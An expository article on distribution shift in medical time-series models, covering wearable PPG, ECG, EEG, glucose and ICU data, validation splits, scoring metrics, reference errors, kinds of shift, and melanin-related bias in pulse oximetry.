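# Distribution shift between patients and measurement settings as a test of medical time-series models

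## What these models estimate and what differs between patients and settings

Medical time-series models are computer programs that use measurements of a person over time to produce an estimate or a diagnosis. The input may be the pulse in a fingertip, the electrical activity of the heart or brain, the sugar level under the skin, or the chart that nurses and machines fill in at an intensive-care bed. The output may be a heart rate, a blood pressure, a seizure alarm or a risk of death. Developers train a model on examples that pair a signal with its true value, then test it on other examples. The relationship between the signal and the true value depends on who the person is, what they are doing and how the recording was made, so a model can be accurate for one group of people and inaccurate for another. A difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on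 is usually called distribution shift.

Estimating heart rate from a smartwatch is a simple case. *WildPPG* (Meier, Demirel and Holz, 2024) describes an older dataset of 15 people who sat or stood in a laboratory for about 1.6 hours each. A model tuned on recordings like these might then be used on a trip up a mountain. Meier and colleagues recorded 16 volunteers on such a trip. In one day, the volunteers traveled from Zurich to the Jungfraujoch railway station, 3,460 meters above sea level, walked through an ice cave below freezing, and several times climbed four floors of stairs as fast as they could bear.

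A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the wrist and detecting how much comes back. In the cold, less blood reaches the skin and the pulse signal weakens. Climbing stairs moves the arm, which adds another rhythm to the signal. Someone who takes two steps a second may shake the sensor 120 times a minute, which is a believable heart rate, while their heart beats at 160. When the movement and the heartbeat have the same frequency, a model can't separate them by frequency alone. These problems don't arise when someone sits still in a warm room, so a model's score may be correct for the laboratory while its reading for someone climbing stairs is wrong. A good score on one dataset therefore may not predict the model's accuracy for the next patient.

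### The signals and their reference measurements

Every score compares the model's output with a reference measurement, a trusted value for the same person at the same time. Many papers call this the ground truth. The type of reference varies a good deal between signals.

The watch uses photoplethysmography, or PPG. A small lamp lights the skin and a sensor measures the light reflected back. Hospital oximeters use the same method, but they usually clip onto a finger and measure the light that passes through it. Each heartbeat sends out a wave of blood that briefly widens the arteries and changes the amount of light reaching the sensor. According to *pyPPG*, which describes a software toolbox for the signal, the shape of the wave depends on the heart, the stiffness and width of the vessels, blood pressure, the nervous system and breathing. Researchers therefore try to estimate more from it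 than heart rate. The reference measurement for heart rate is an electrocardiogram, and for oxygen saturation (the share of hemoglobin that carries oxygen) it is a laboratory analysis of arterial blood. For blood pressure, it is an inflatable cuff or, in intensive care, an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery with a pressure sensor attached.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a sharp spike, and the time between spikes gives the heart rate, so the ECG can serve as a reference for PPG. Models also use the ECG as an input. Some take a ten-second tracing with a normal rhythm and estimate whether the person has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026) lists the references used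 in such studies, which are an earlier diagnosis, atrial fibrillation on another ECG, or long-term monitoring, sometimes with a device under the skin. Other models estimate whether the heart pumps weakly. Their reference is an ultrasound scan of the heart, as in the trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

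Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Models use it to detect seizures or to divide a night's sleep into stages. For both tasks, trained people rather than an instrument provide the reference labels, and the majority label from several readers is commonly treated as the truth.

A continuous glucose monitor has a thin sensor just under the skin that gives a glucose reading every few minutes. The usual task is to forecast the glucose level, for example half an hour ahead, and the forecast is usually compared with the same sensor's reading at that later time. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by some minutes. A model can therefore forecast the sensor reading well and still be off from the blood value that a finger prick would give.

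Intensive-care charts contain separate measurements rather than a continuous waveform. *ViSTA* (2026) uses eleven, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, urine output and several blood tests. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for intensive-care models, arranges the first day of each stay in a grid of 84 variables by 24 hours. Only about 11 to 15 percent of the cells hold a value, because staff measure different things at different intervals, often in response to how the patient is doing. Models use this grid to estimate whether the patient will die, how many more days the stay will last, or whether the kidneys will fail. Researchers check these estimates against the later part of the same hospital record.

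### The person, the routine and the recording

Some differences come from the patient, such as age. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and part of the wave reflects wherever vessels branch or narrow. In young, elastic arteries, the reflected wave returns to the heart after the peak. In stiff arteries, it arrives early enough to add to the peak, which changes the shape of the pulse (Bertrand, Goury and colleagues, 2025, *Applied physiology at the bedside*). Skin pigment and tissue thickness alter how much light returns to a PPG sensor. Disease can change what a correct measurement means. A mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg normally keeps blood flow to the organs steady, but it may be too low for someone with long-standing high blood pressure.

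Meals, sleep, exercise and treatment also change the recordings. A glucose trace after a large dinner looks little like one from a night's sleep, and an insulin dose that no sensor records can change the glucose curve an hour later. PPG signals are cleaner at night. In intensive care, treatment can mask the illness. A drip that tightens the blood vessels may hold a patient in septic shock at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, the minimum that guidelines recommend, so the patient's blood pressure readings resemble those of someone who doesn't need the drug.

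Recordings also differ for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) lists many for PPG, including the color and strength of the light, gaps between sensor and skin, contact pressure, stray daylight and the height of the wrist relative to the heart. A software filter that removes slow drifts can also distort the pulse shape if its cutoff is too high. For EEG, a headband designed for quick use in emergencies may have ten electrodes, while a full recording uses many more. Hospital charts differ because procedures do. If one hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in nearly every patient and another measures it only when a doctor is worried, a missing lactate value means something different in each.

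The groups overlap. Cold, for example, counts as a recording condition, but it acts through the body by reducing blood flow to the skin, and it is part of a postal worker's winter routine. The grouping is still useful because each source of variation needs a different test. Testing whether a model works for people whose arteries differ from those in its training data requires new people. Testing a change of meals or medication requires more days of data from the same people, and testing a change of device requires the same people to wear both devices. Statisticians also classify shifts more formally as covariate, label, concept or measurement shift, according to which part of the relationship between the signal and the true value changes.

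### Windows, splits and scores

Most models work on a window, a short stretch cut from a longer recording. In *Multi-site PPG*, Shao, Ye and colleagues (2026) cut days of pulse recordings into 8-second windows that start one second apart, so neighboring windows share seven seconds. In *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that using short windows leaves out a person's history, and therefore what is normal for that person.

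Developers keep some windows back for testing and commonly choose them in one of two ways. A window-wise split assigns windows at random, so Anna's 9:00 window may land in the training data and her 9:01 window in the test data. A subject-wise split keeps each person's windows together, so all of Anna's go to one side. Testing on people who are also in the training data can be fair if the device will serve only people who have already supplied data, but not if the claim is about new patients. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) state the rule that whatever will be new when the model goes into use must also be new in the test.

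By the same reasoning, a study can have fewer independent observations than windows. Baygin and colleagues use 600 EEG windows, 20 from each of 30 people. If windows from one person have a correlation ρ with each other, the number of independent observations is roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of windows and m is the number per person. With ρ = 0.6, this is about 48, and as ρ approaches 1 it falls to 30, the number of people. Researchers seldom know ρ, so it is safer to use the number of people as the sample size.

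Testing on an external dataset goes beyond a subject-wise split because the data come from other people's measurements, made with other devices or in another place, as well as from new patients. For example, a model might be trained on charts from one hospital and tested on charts from a hospital in another country. Pooling the two hospitals' charts and then splitting by patient would not test the model on a new hospital, because both hospitals would be in the training data.

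For quantities such as heart rate, the common score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors. If the true rates are 70, 80 and 150 beats per minute and the model predicts 72, 79 and 132, the errors are 2, 1 and 18 and the MAE is 7. This average looks tolerable but hides the large error on the one reading taken during exercise. An MAE should also be compared with a baseline, such as ignoring the signal and always predicting the median. This gives the lowest MAE of any constant prediction on the data the median was computed from, and it can be hard to beat when most values are alike. In the intensive-care data of Ill and colleagues, the median remaining stay is about a day and a half, while a few long stays pull the mean to around three days.

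Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for yes-or-no questions. An AUROC of 0.8 for predicting death means that, in 80 percent of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of cases the model correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly rules out. If 5 in 100 people have seizures and a model predicts "no seizure" for everyone, its accuracy is 95 percent but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

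AUROC and balanced accuracy don't show how far to trust an alarm. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that correctly identifies 68 percent of sick people and 96 percent of healthy people. Among 100 sick and 100 healthy people, it raises 68 true alarms and 4 false ones. With 1,900 healthy people instead of 100, it raises 76 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are wrong, though AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same in both groups. A model can also rank patients perfectly but assign them the wrong risks, such as a 10 percent risk for people of whom 40 percent fall ill.

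### Errors in the reference

All these scores are calculated as if the reference were correct, but every reference has faults; chest straps, for example, slip. Shao and colleagues discarded about 16 percent of their windows because the ECG was unusable, most of them from two participants. Meier and colleagues, who used gel electrodes, lost 2.7 percent. Discarding unusable windows is sensible, but if straps slip most during hard movement, the score leaves out the hardest moments. Shao and colleagues also dropped windows with very irregular heartbeats, which would exclude many windows from anyone in atrial fibrillation.

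Arterial lines can also give inaccurate readings. Air bubbles, clots or a kink in the tube flatten the pressure wave, so the measured peak (systolic) pressure is too low. A system that oscillates too freely exaggerates the peak, which happens in up to a third of critically ill patients, according to *Towards the automatic detection and correction of abnormal arterial pressure waveforms*. Mean pressure is affected much less. Part of a model's error on systolic pressure therefore comes from the arterial line.

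Expert readers can disagree about the same recording. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had at least five experts read each of 604 EEG recordings. Some of the researchers work for the maker of the EEG device in the study. Agreement among the five experts who read every recording was 70.5 percent on recordings with a majority verdict. The number of recordings that counted as prolonged seizures ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three experts formed the majority. Agreement also varies in sleep staging. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* gives a published range of 0.46 to 0.89 for kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

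Diagnoses in medical records reflect the practices of the health system that made them. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* points out that whether someone has a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation depends partly on symptoms, how long the episodes last and race. A model trained on such diagnoses therefore partly predicts who gets diagnosed.

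The definition of kidney injury differs between studies. Ill and colleagues count a patient as a case if creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises on the second day to 1.5 times its first-day low, or by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. They give no label to patients without the necessary blood tests. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) counts only stage 3, the most severe grade. A creatinine rise from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/dL meets the wider definition but not the creatinine threshold for stage 3.

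## Why the same signal can mean different things in two people

The correct output for a blood test can depend on how a study defines kidney injury, but for other signals it can differ between two patients even when everyone agrees on the definition. For example, two people may have pulse waves of almost the same shape but quite different blood pressures. According to *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026), the relationship between pulse wave and blood pressure varies greatly between people, depending on their age and how stiff their arteries are. A model trained on many people learns something like an average of these relationships, and how well that average fits a new patient depends on how that patient differs from the people in the training data.

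### Four distributions and four kinds of shift

Call the signal x and the true value y. P(x) is how often each signal occurs, and P(y) is how often each true value occurs. P(y|x), read "y given x", is the spread of true values among people with the same signal, and this is what a model tries to learn. P(x|y) is the spread of signals among people with the same true value. There are two ways to build the joint distribution of signals and true values from these pieces:

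P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

If the joint distribution changes, at least one factor on each side must change with it. None of the four can therefore change alone.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A heart-rate model developed on people at rest receives more fast pulses when its users exercise, but a clean pulse of 150 beats a minute still means a heart rate of 150. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. That is covariate shift only if the same signal implies the same answer at any age, which is probably not true for blood pressure estimated from a pulse wave.

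In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, atrial fibrillation is more common among patients at a heart clinic than among people who buy a smartwatch, but an ECG taken during an episode looks much the same in both groups. Blood-pressure datasets differ a good deal in P(y). *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares the systolic pressures in four datasets with those in the training data, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average amount the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The distances ranged from 5.95 to 18.82 mmHg. They measure differences only in P(y), so they don't show whether P(x|y) stayed the same, as label shift requires.

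In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced the signs of inflammation used in Sepsis-2 with signs of failing organs, so the same chart could count as sepsis under the old criteria but not under the new ones.

In measurement shift, the recording changes but the patients don't, so P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The developers notice that the input data differ and reweight the training data to resemble the new hospital's. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The developers should calibrate the measurements instead. Engineers who know the form of a distortion can sometimes remove it before the model receives the data. In EEG, for example, the reference voltage wanders and adds a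 similar offset to neighboring electrodes, and subtracting the average of all electrodes largely cancels it.

| Kind of shift | P(x) | P(y) | Signal given true value | True value given signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | usually changes | usually changes | same |
| Label | usually changes | changes | same | usually changes |
| Concept | may change | may change | may change | changes |
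| Measurement | usually changes | same | changes | usually changes |

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that label shift nearly always brings concept shift. In Baygin and colleagues' alarm example, adding healthy people did not change the model's detection and false-alarm rates, which depend on P(x|y), but it lowered the chance that an alarm was right, which depends on P(y|x), from 94 to 47 percent.

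Measurement shift usually has the same effect. Once a thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, a reading of 38.2 °C means a true temperature of 37.7 °C instead of 38.2 °C. González and colleagues nevertheless class a partly damaged sensor as covariate shift, with P(y|x) unchanged. That works if the fault only makes some readings rarer, for example by dropping the weakest signals, without changing what the others mean, but not for the thermometer.

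Covariate shift excludes concept shift by definition. Covariate shift and label shift can both hold exactly only when no sick person ever produces a signal that a healthy person could produce. Butler and colleagues judge that joint shifts, in which several of the four distributions change at once, are more common than not in healthcare.

A change in P(x) alone doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the average recorded heart rate on a ward rises by 8 beats a minute. The patients may be sicker, in which case the extra alarms may be correct, or a monitor may be reading too high and need repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for models in use, where the true values often arrive late or never. Its method reproduces the observed change on older data with known answers, treating changes in the population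 and faults in the data separately. In tests with simulated faults, this separation generally gave better estimates of the model's performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

A change in hospital routine can also change the data, even if the patients stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the measurements staff could have taken from those they took. If a hospital starts to order lactate for everyone, the recorded values become healthier on average, which changes P(x). The presence of a lactate value also no longer suggests that a doctor was worried, so P(y|x) changes as well.

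### A variable that nobody recorded

The link from signal to true value can change in a population even though it's the same as before in every kind of person. This happens when something affects the true value and nobody recorded it. Call it u. It could be the stiffness of the arteries, a drug or, for a sensor that uses light, skin pigment. A model that receives only x has to average over u:

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x, u) P(u|x)

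P(y|x, u) describes the physiology, meaning the true values that go with a signal in one kind of person. P(u|x) is the mix of people who produce that signal. If that mix is different among new patients, P(y|x) changes even when the physiology is identical. For a model that receives only x, this change in population is concept shift.

In an invented example, a person's true blood pressure is y = x + 10u, where x is the pressure in mmHg computed from the pulse wave and u is 1 for people with stiff arteries and 0 for everyone else. The computed pressure is therefore 10 mmHg too low for people with stiff arteries. Suppose that 10 percent of the training patients have stiff arteries and that u is independent of x, so the signal can't be used to tell who they are.

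The prediction from x alone with the lowest root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is x + 1, because the missing part averages 10 × 0.1 = 1. This prediction is 1 too high for 90 percent of the patients and 9 too low for the other 10 percent. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, so its root-mean-square error is 3.

If the model is then used on a population in which 90 percent have stiff arteries, the average squared error is 0.9 × 9² + 0.1 × 1² = 73, and the root-mean-square error is about 8.5 mmHg. The 73 equals 8² + 3² because the predictions are 8 mmHg too low on average and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg around that average, the same as in training.

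A monitor on the input signals would raise no alarm, because P(x) hasn't changed. Reweighting can't help either. It weights each training example by the ratio of the new P(x) to the old one, which is 1 everywhere here, so the reweighted model is still x + 1. More training patients from the same population would only make the estimate of x + 1 more precise. If u is recorded, a developer can fit x + 10u, which is right for everyone in both populations. The training data must include some people with stiff arteries, though, because the model can't learn the extra 10 mmHg without them.

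Without data on u, we can't tell from x and y whether the physiology or the mix of patients changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of a treatment and its recovery rate when the severity of disease is unrecorded. If the patients become sicker, fewer of those treated recover, even though the treatment works as well as before.

In reality, stiff arteries would also change the pulse wave, so u would affect both x and y. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show that a change in P(u) can then change P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) all at once, while the distribution of x and y among people with the same u stays fixed. They found all four changes in each of eight benchmark tables, including ones on diabetes, high blood pressure and hospital readmission. The sizes they report are doubtful, because they measure the changes by mutual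 information, which can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, and seven of their eight values for concept shift are near 2. The estimates therefore can't establish that concept shift is the largest of the four.

### When the patient's covariates help and when they harm

Giving the model more information about the patient is the obvious remedy, and it fully solves the problem in the invented example. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, consider a disease y that changes a signal x, such as an ECG, and a covariate v, such as age or body mass index, that also changes the signal. They show that whether it is safe to give the model v depends on how v and the disease are related.

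If v is a cause of the disease, as age is for many heart conditions, the model should receive it. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x, v) is proportional to P(x|y, v) × P(y|v), and neither factor depends on P(v), the distribution of ages in the population. If the new population is older but otherwise alike, P(y|x, v) stays the same, so a model that learned it from both the ECG and the age is still correct. A model that uses only the ECG has averaged over the ages in its training data, and that average is wrong for the older population.

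It's different if v merely accompanies the disease. Suppose one hospital records its sickest patients with a portable ECG machine, and v is the type of machine. Another hospital may use portable machines for everyone. P(v|y) then varies between hospitals, and P(y|x, v) depends on it, so a model that has learned to treat the portable machine as a sign of illness will be wrong at the second hospital. Butler and colleagues describe a similar case with donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription predicts severe dementia soon afterward in a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, but the patient's symptoms are much milder if the clinic prescribes it at the first signs.

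Blaas and colleagues simulated both situations. In one simulation, a high x pointed to disease when v was 0 and to health when v was 1, and 40 percent of the training population had v = 1. Once more than 80 percent of the new population had v = 1, the model without v did worse than guessing, while the model with v stayed as good as any model could be. In another simulation, the disease affected the signal far more strongly than v did, and adding v made almost no difference. When v merely accompanied the disease, neither model was robust, and which did better depended on the numbers chosen for the simulation.

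They then used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients, and raised the share of people over 74 in the test data from 25 to 90 percent. Most scores fell. Adding age as an input helped slightly for heart attacks and conduction disturbances and didn't lower AUROC for any of the four diagnoses. The gain may have been small partly because the ECG already carries information about age. A model could explain 64 percent of the variance in age from the signal. The test conditions were also favorable, because the researchers made the older population by resampling the same dataset by age, so people of the same age had the same disease rates and the same kinds of ECG. A real second hospital might have different disease rates at the same age. A developer with some diagnoses from that hospital can check this by counting cases at each age.

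Evidence from other data mostly favors adding covariates. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) tested models with and without age, sex and body mass index and concludes that these are critical for reliable estimates. Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy in new environments with different sets of covariates. A model built from decision trees reached 69.9 percent with only the clearly causal covariates, 76.7 percent with arguably causal ones added and 77.0 percent with all of them. For a neural network, going from the second set to the full set lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.8 to 73.3 percent. Facts about the person, such as age, are probably safer to add than records of staff decisions, such as a prescription or the choice of machine, because those decisions can differ at the next hospital.

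### Splitting a drop in performance into parts

When true values are available for the new patients, a developer can use the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from a different mix of signals and how much from a changed link between signal and true value. P is the training population and Q is the new one. R_P(x) is the model's average error on people in P with signal x, and R_Q(x) is the same average for people in Q.

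The two can only be compared on signals that occur in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared population S, in which each signal has a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its frequencies in P and Q. The weight is large for signals that are common in both and close to zero for signals that are rare in either. The rise in error from P to Q is then the sum of three differences:

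- The average of R_P over S minus the average of R_P over P. This is large when the new population has more of the cases that the model already found hard in training.
- The average of R_Q over S minus the average of R_P over S. The signals are the same on both sides, so this is the part due to a changed link, P(y|x).
- The average of R_Q over Q minus the average of R_Q over S. This is large when the model does badly on signals that were rare or absent in training.

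In an invented example, x records only whether a motion sensor registers rest or movement. In training, 80 percent of the windows are at rest, and a heart-rate model has an MAE of 2 beats a minute at rest and 7 during movement. Among new users, 20 percent of the windows are at rest, and the MAE is 3 at rest and 10 during movement. The overall MAE is therefore 3.0 in training and 8.6 among the new users. The formula for S gives rest and movement equal weight, so R_P averages 4.5 over S and R_Q averages 6.5. Of the 5.6 increase in MAE, 1.5 comes from more of the familiar hard cases, 2.0 from the changed link between x and heart rate, and 2.1 from windows that were uncommon in training.

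With real signals, nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict from x whether an example comes from P or Q. The shared examples are those it can't classify reliably. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each training example by its estimated probability of coming from Q, and each new example by its estimated probability of coming from P. The weighted averages of the errors then estimate the two average errors over S.

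One test of the method used census data to predict whether someone has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Education was deliberately left out, so it played the role of u. Accuracy in Maryland was 61 percent, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed link between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent without any retraining on Maryland data. In another test, the training data contained only people up to age 25, and the method attributed most of the loss to people who were rare in training. Training on all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When young people were overrepresented but older people were still included, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

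The method needs labels from both populations because R_Q is an average of errors, which can't be computed without true values. For a wearable, this means fitting some of the new users with an ECG strap. The two populations must also overlap. If nobody moved during training, R_P for movement doesn't exist, and no calculation can show whether movement means something different among the new users.

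The overlap requirement is hard to meet with raw recordings. A ten-second waveform contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier may tell two hospitals' machines apart from the background noise alone, which leaves almost nothing in S. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) note in *Mandoline* that reweighting struggles with high-dimensional data and with populations that don't overlap. They ask users to write yes-or-no rules for how the populations may differ, and reweight on those rules. On text and image tasks, this estimated performance up to three times more accurately than standard methods. Cai and colleagues likewise allow a few chosen features, such as age or the amount of movement, in place of the whole signal. The result then depends on which features are chosen.

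The shares also depend on the order of the steps. In the invented heart-rate case, changing the mix of rest and movement first would assign 2.6 beats to the changed link, while changing the link first would assign it 1.4. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses this problem with Shapley values, which average each cause's share over all possible orders. Population averages can also hide a group that fares much worse, and the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for such groups within each part of the drop.

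Cai and colleagues' method would correctly attribute the entire loss in the stiff-arteries example to a changed link, but it would not identify arterial stiffness as the reason. A faulty sensor could produce the same result, so someone with medical or technical knowledge still has to find the cause.

### Reading a drop in score

A model can also score worse because the new patients are harder for any model to predict. MAE is especially sensitive to this because it tends to grow with the spread of the true values. Suppose systolic pressures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in one group and 20 mmHg in another. Always predicting each group's average gives an MAE of about 8 mmHg in the narrow group and 16 mmHg in the wide one. A model that explains three quarters of the variance in both groups has an MAE of about 4 mmHg in the narrow group and 8 mmHg in the wide one. Its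 error is twice as large in the wide group, but in both groups it is half the error of predicting the average.

A model that has learned very little can still have a modest MAE. In one example from *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026), the MAE for diastolic pressure was 9.16 mmHg, but the predictions explained less than 9 percent of the variance. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (2025) guards against this by reporting a scaled error, which compares the model's MAE with that of a constant baseline that always predicts the median of the training data.

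*Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026) tested a model with a Google Pixel Watch on people left out of the training data. The model's MAE for systolic pressure was 9.13 mmHg, compared with 15.14 for predicting the training average and 14.33 for answering 120/80 for everyone. The gain for diastolic pressure was much smaller, 7.77 against 9.26 for the 120/80 answer. The standard deviation of the systolic errors was 5.60 for the model and 5.48 for both constants. A standard deviation that small is compatible with an MAE of about 15 only if it is the spread within each person, averaged over people. If so, the model estimated each person's usual pressure better than a constant did, perhaps from demographic inputs, but it didn't follow the rises and falls within a person.

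When a model is compared with a constant prediction, the choice of constant matters under label shift. If the new patients' pressures are 15 mmHg higher than those in training, the training median is a poor guess for them and almost any model will beat it. The median of the new group is a stricter baseline.

A constant baseline gives the minimum a model should beat, and a model trained on data from the new site shows how much better it could do. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, recommends measuring a drop against a model trained on the test population, because a comparison with the old population's score overstates the shift when the new population is harder to predict. In the stiff-arteries example, a model trained on the new patients would predict x + 9 and have a root-mean-square error of 3, so the rise from 3 to 8.5 is entirely due to the shift and not to harder patients.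 Now suppose a transferred model has an MAE of 9 at a new hospital where a constant gets 10. If a locally trained model gets 5, the transferred one has lost most of its value. If the local model gets 8.5, the signals carry little information about these patients, and retraining would reduce the error by only 0.5.

Jeanselme and colleagues applied this comparison to 31,692 intensive-care patients, predicting survival from 21 laboratory tests taken on the first day. They trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, cut the weekday training set to the size of the weekend one, and tested both models on the same weekend patients. Comparing a weekend score with a weekday score would have mixed several effects, because patients admitted at weekends tend to do worse and staff order tests differently. The gap between the two models was small, averaging between 0.011 and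 0.020 for each of seven ways of handling the laboratory records, on a scale that works like AUROC. The standard deviation was about 0.01, so the ranking of the seven is uncertain.

The quality of a locally trained model is limited by the local data. Blaas and colleagues couldn't train one for their older populations because about 3,500 recordings were too few for their network. Comparing a transferred model with a weak local one makes the transferred model look better than it is.

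AUROC depends on who the patients are, because ranking a ward of similar patients by risk is harder than ranking a mixture of the very ill and the nearly well. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two benchmarks for the c-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes. The first is the value expected among the new patients if the model's risks were correct, and the second is the value obtained by refitting the model on those patients. If the observed score matches the first benchmark, the mix of patients explains the change in AUROC between the original and new patients.

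A model's performance can vary widely between groups of patients. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* tested one model, which predicts recovery after a type of bleeding around the brain, on many groups. Its c-statistic averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.84, probably in part because the mix of patients differed. A steady AUROC doesn't prove that a model is safe. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* cites a sepsis competition in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions were less useful than making none.

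## Controlled measurements of skin, sensor position and movement

When a model scores lower at a new hospital, the cause is usually hard to identify from the drop alone, because the patients, devices and staff habits all change at once. Controlled measurements get closer to the cause because researchers change one condition, or compare people who differ in one respect, and take a reference measurement at the same time. The best example is pulse oximetry, which uses light to estimate the oxygen in arterial blood. Researchers have tested it on simulated skin, pigs, healthy volunteers and intensive-care patients, and they largely understand why people with dark skin get different readings.

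### How an oximeter turns light into a percentage

A pulse oximeter sends red and infrared light through a fingertip. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than hemoglobin that carries oxygen, while in the infrared the two differ much less. For each color, the device divides the change in light over one pulse by the average light level. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

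R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

T is the average amount of light that gets through, and ΔT is the change in that light over one pulse. Dividing by T removes the effect of anything that blocks a constant share of the light, such as bone. When the blood loses oxygen, it absorbs more red light, and R rises.

Manufacturers convert R to a percentage with a calibration curve. Healthy volunteers breathe air with more and more nitrogen, so their oxygen saturation falls in steps. At each step, staff record R and draw arterial blood for laboratory analysis. The manufacturer then fits a curve, often a straight line:

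SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

SpO2 is the oximeter's estimate of oxygen saturation, and SaO2 is the value from arterial blood. A common textbook calibration line is SpO2 = 110 − 25R, which gives 95 percent for an R of 0.6 and 90 percent for an R of 0.8.

The curve is an average over the volunteers, about 85 percent of whom usually have light skin, according to Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. Melanin, the skin's pigment, therefore acts like the unrecorded arterial stiffness in the earlier blood-pressure example. The curve fits the people who made up most of the calibration group and is off for the rest. Benner and colleagues point out that choosing mostly dark-skinned volunteers would only reverse the error, giving light-skinned people readings that are too low and more false alarms.

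### Why melanin shifts the reading

Although melanin doesn't pulse, dividing by the average light level doesn't completely cancel its effect. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The light source, a light-emitting diode (LED), emits a band of wavelengths that can be more than 80 nanometers wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood has a longer average wavelength. Oxygen-poor hemoglobin absorbs less at those longer wavelengths, which makes the red pulsation smaller, so R falls and the displayed saturation rises.

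In an invented example, half of a red LED's light is at 650 nanometers and half at 670, and each pulse of blood removes 2.0 percent of the first and 1.6 percent of the second. If both halves reach the blood equally, the red pulsation is 1.8 percent. If melanin instead lets through 20 percent of the light at 650 and 30 percent at 670, the shorter wavelength supplies only 40 percent of the remaining light, and the pulsation is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.76 percent. With an infrared pulsation of 2 percent in both cases, R drops from 0.90 to 0.88, and the textbook line gives an oxygen saturation of 88.0 percent instead of 87.5. A laser emits almost a single wavelength, so melanin would dim its light without changing the share that each pulse removes.

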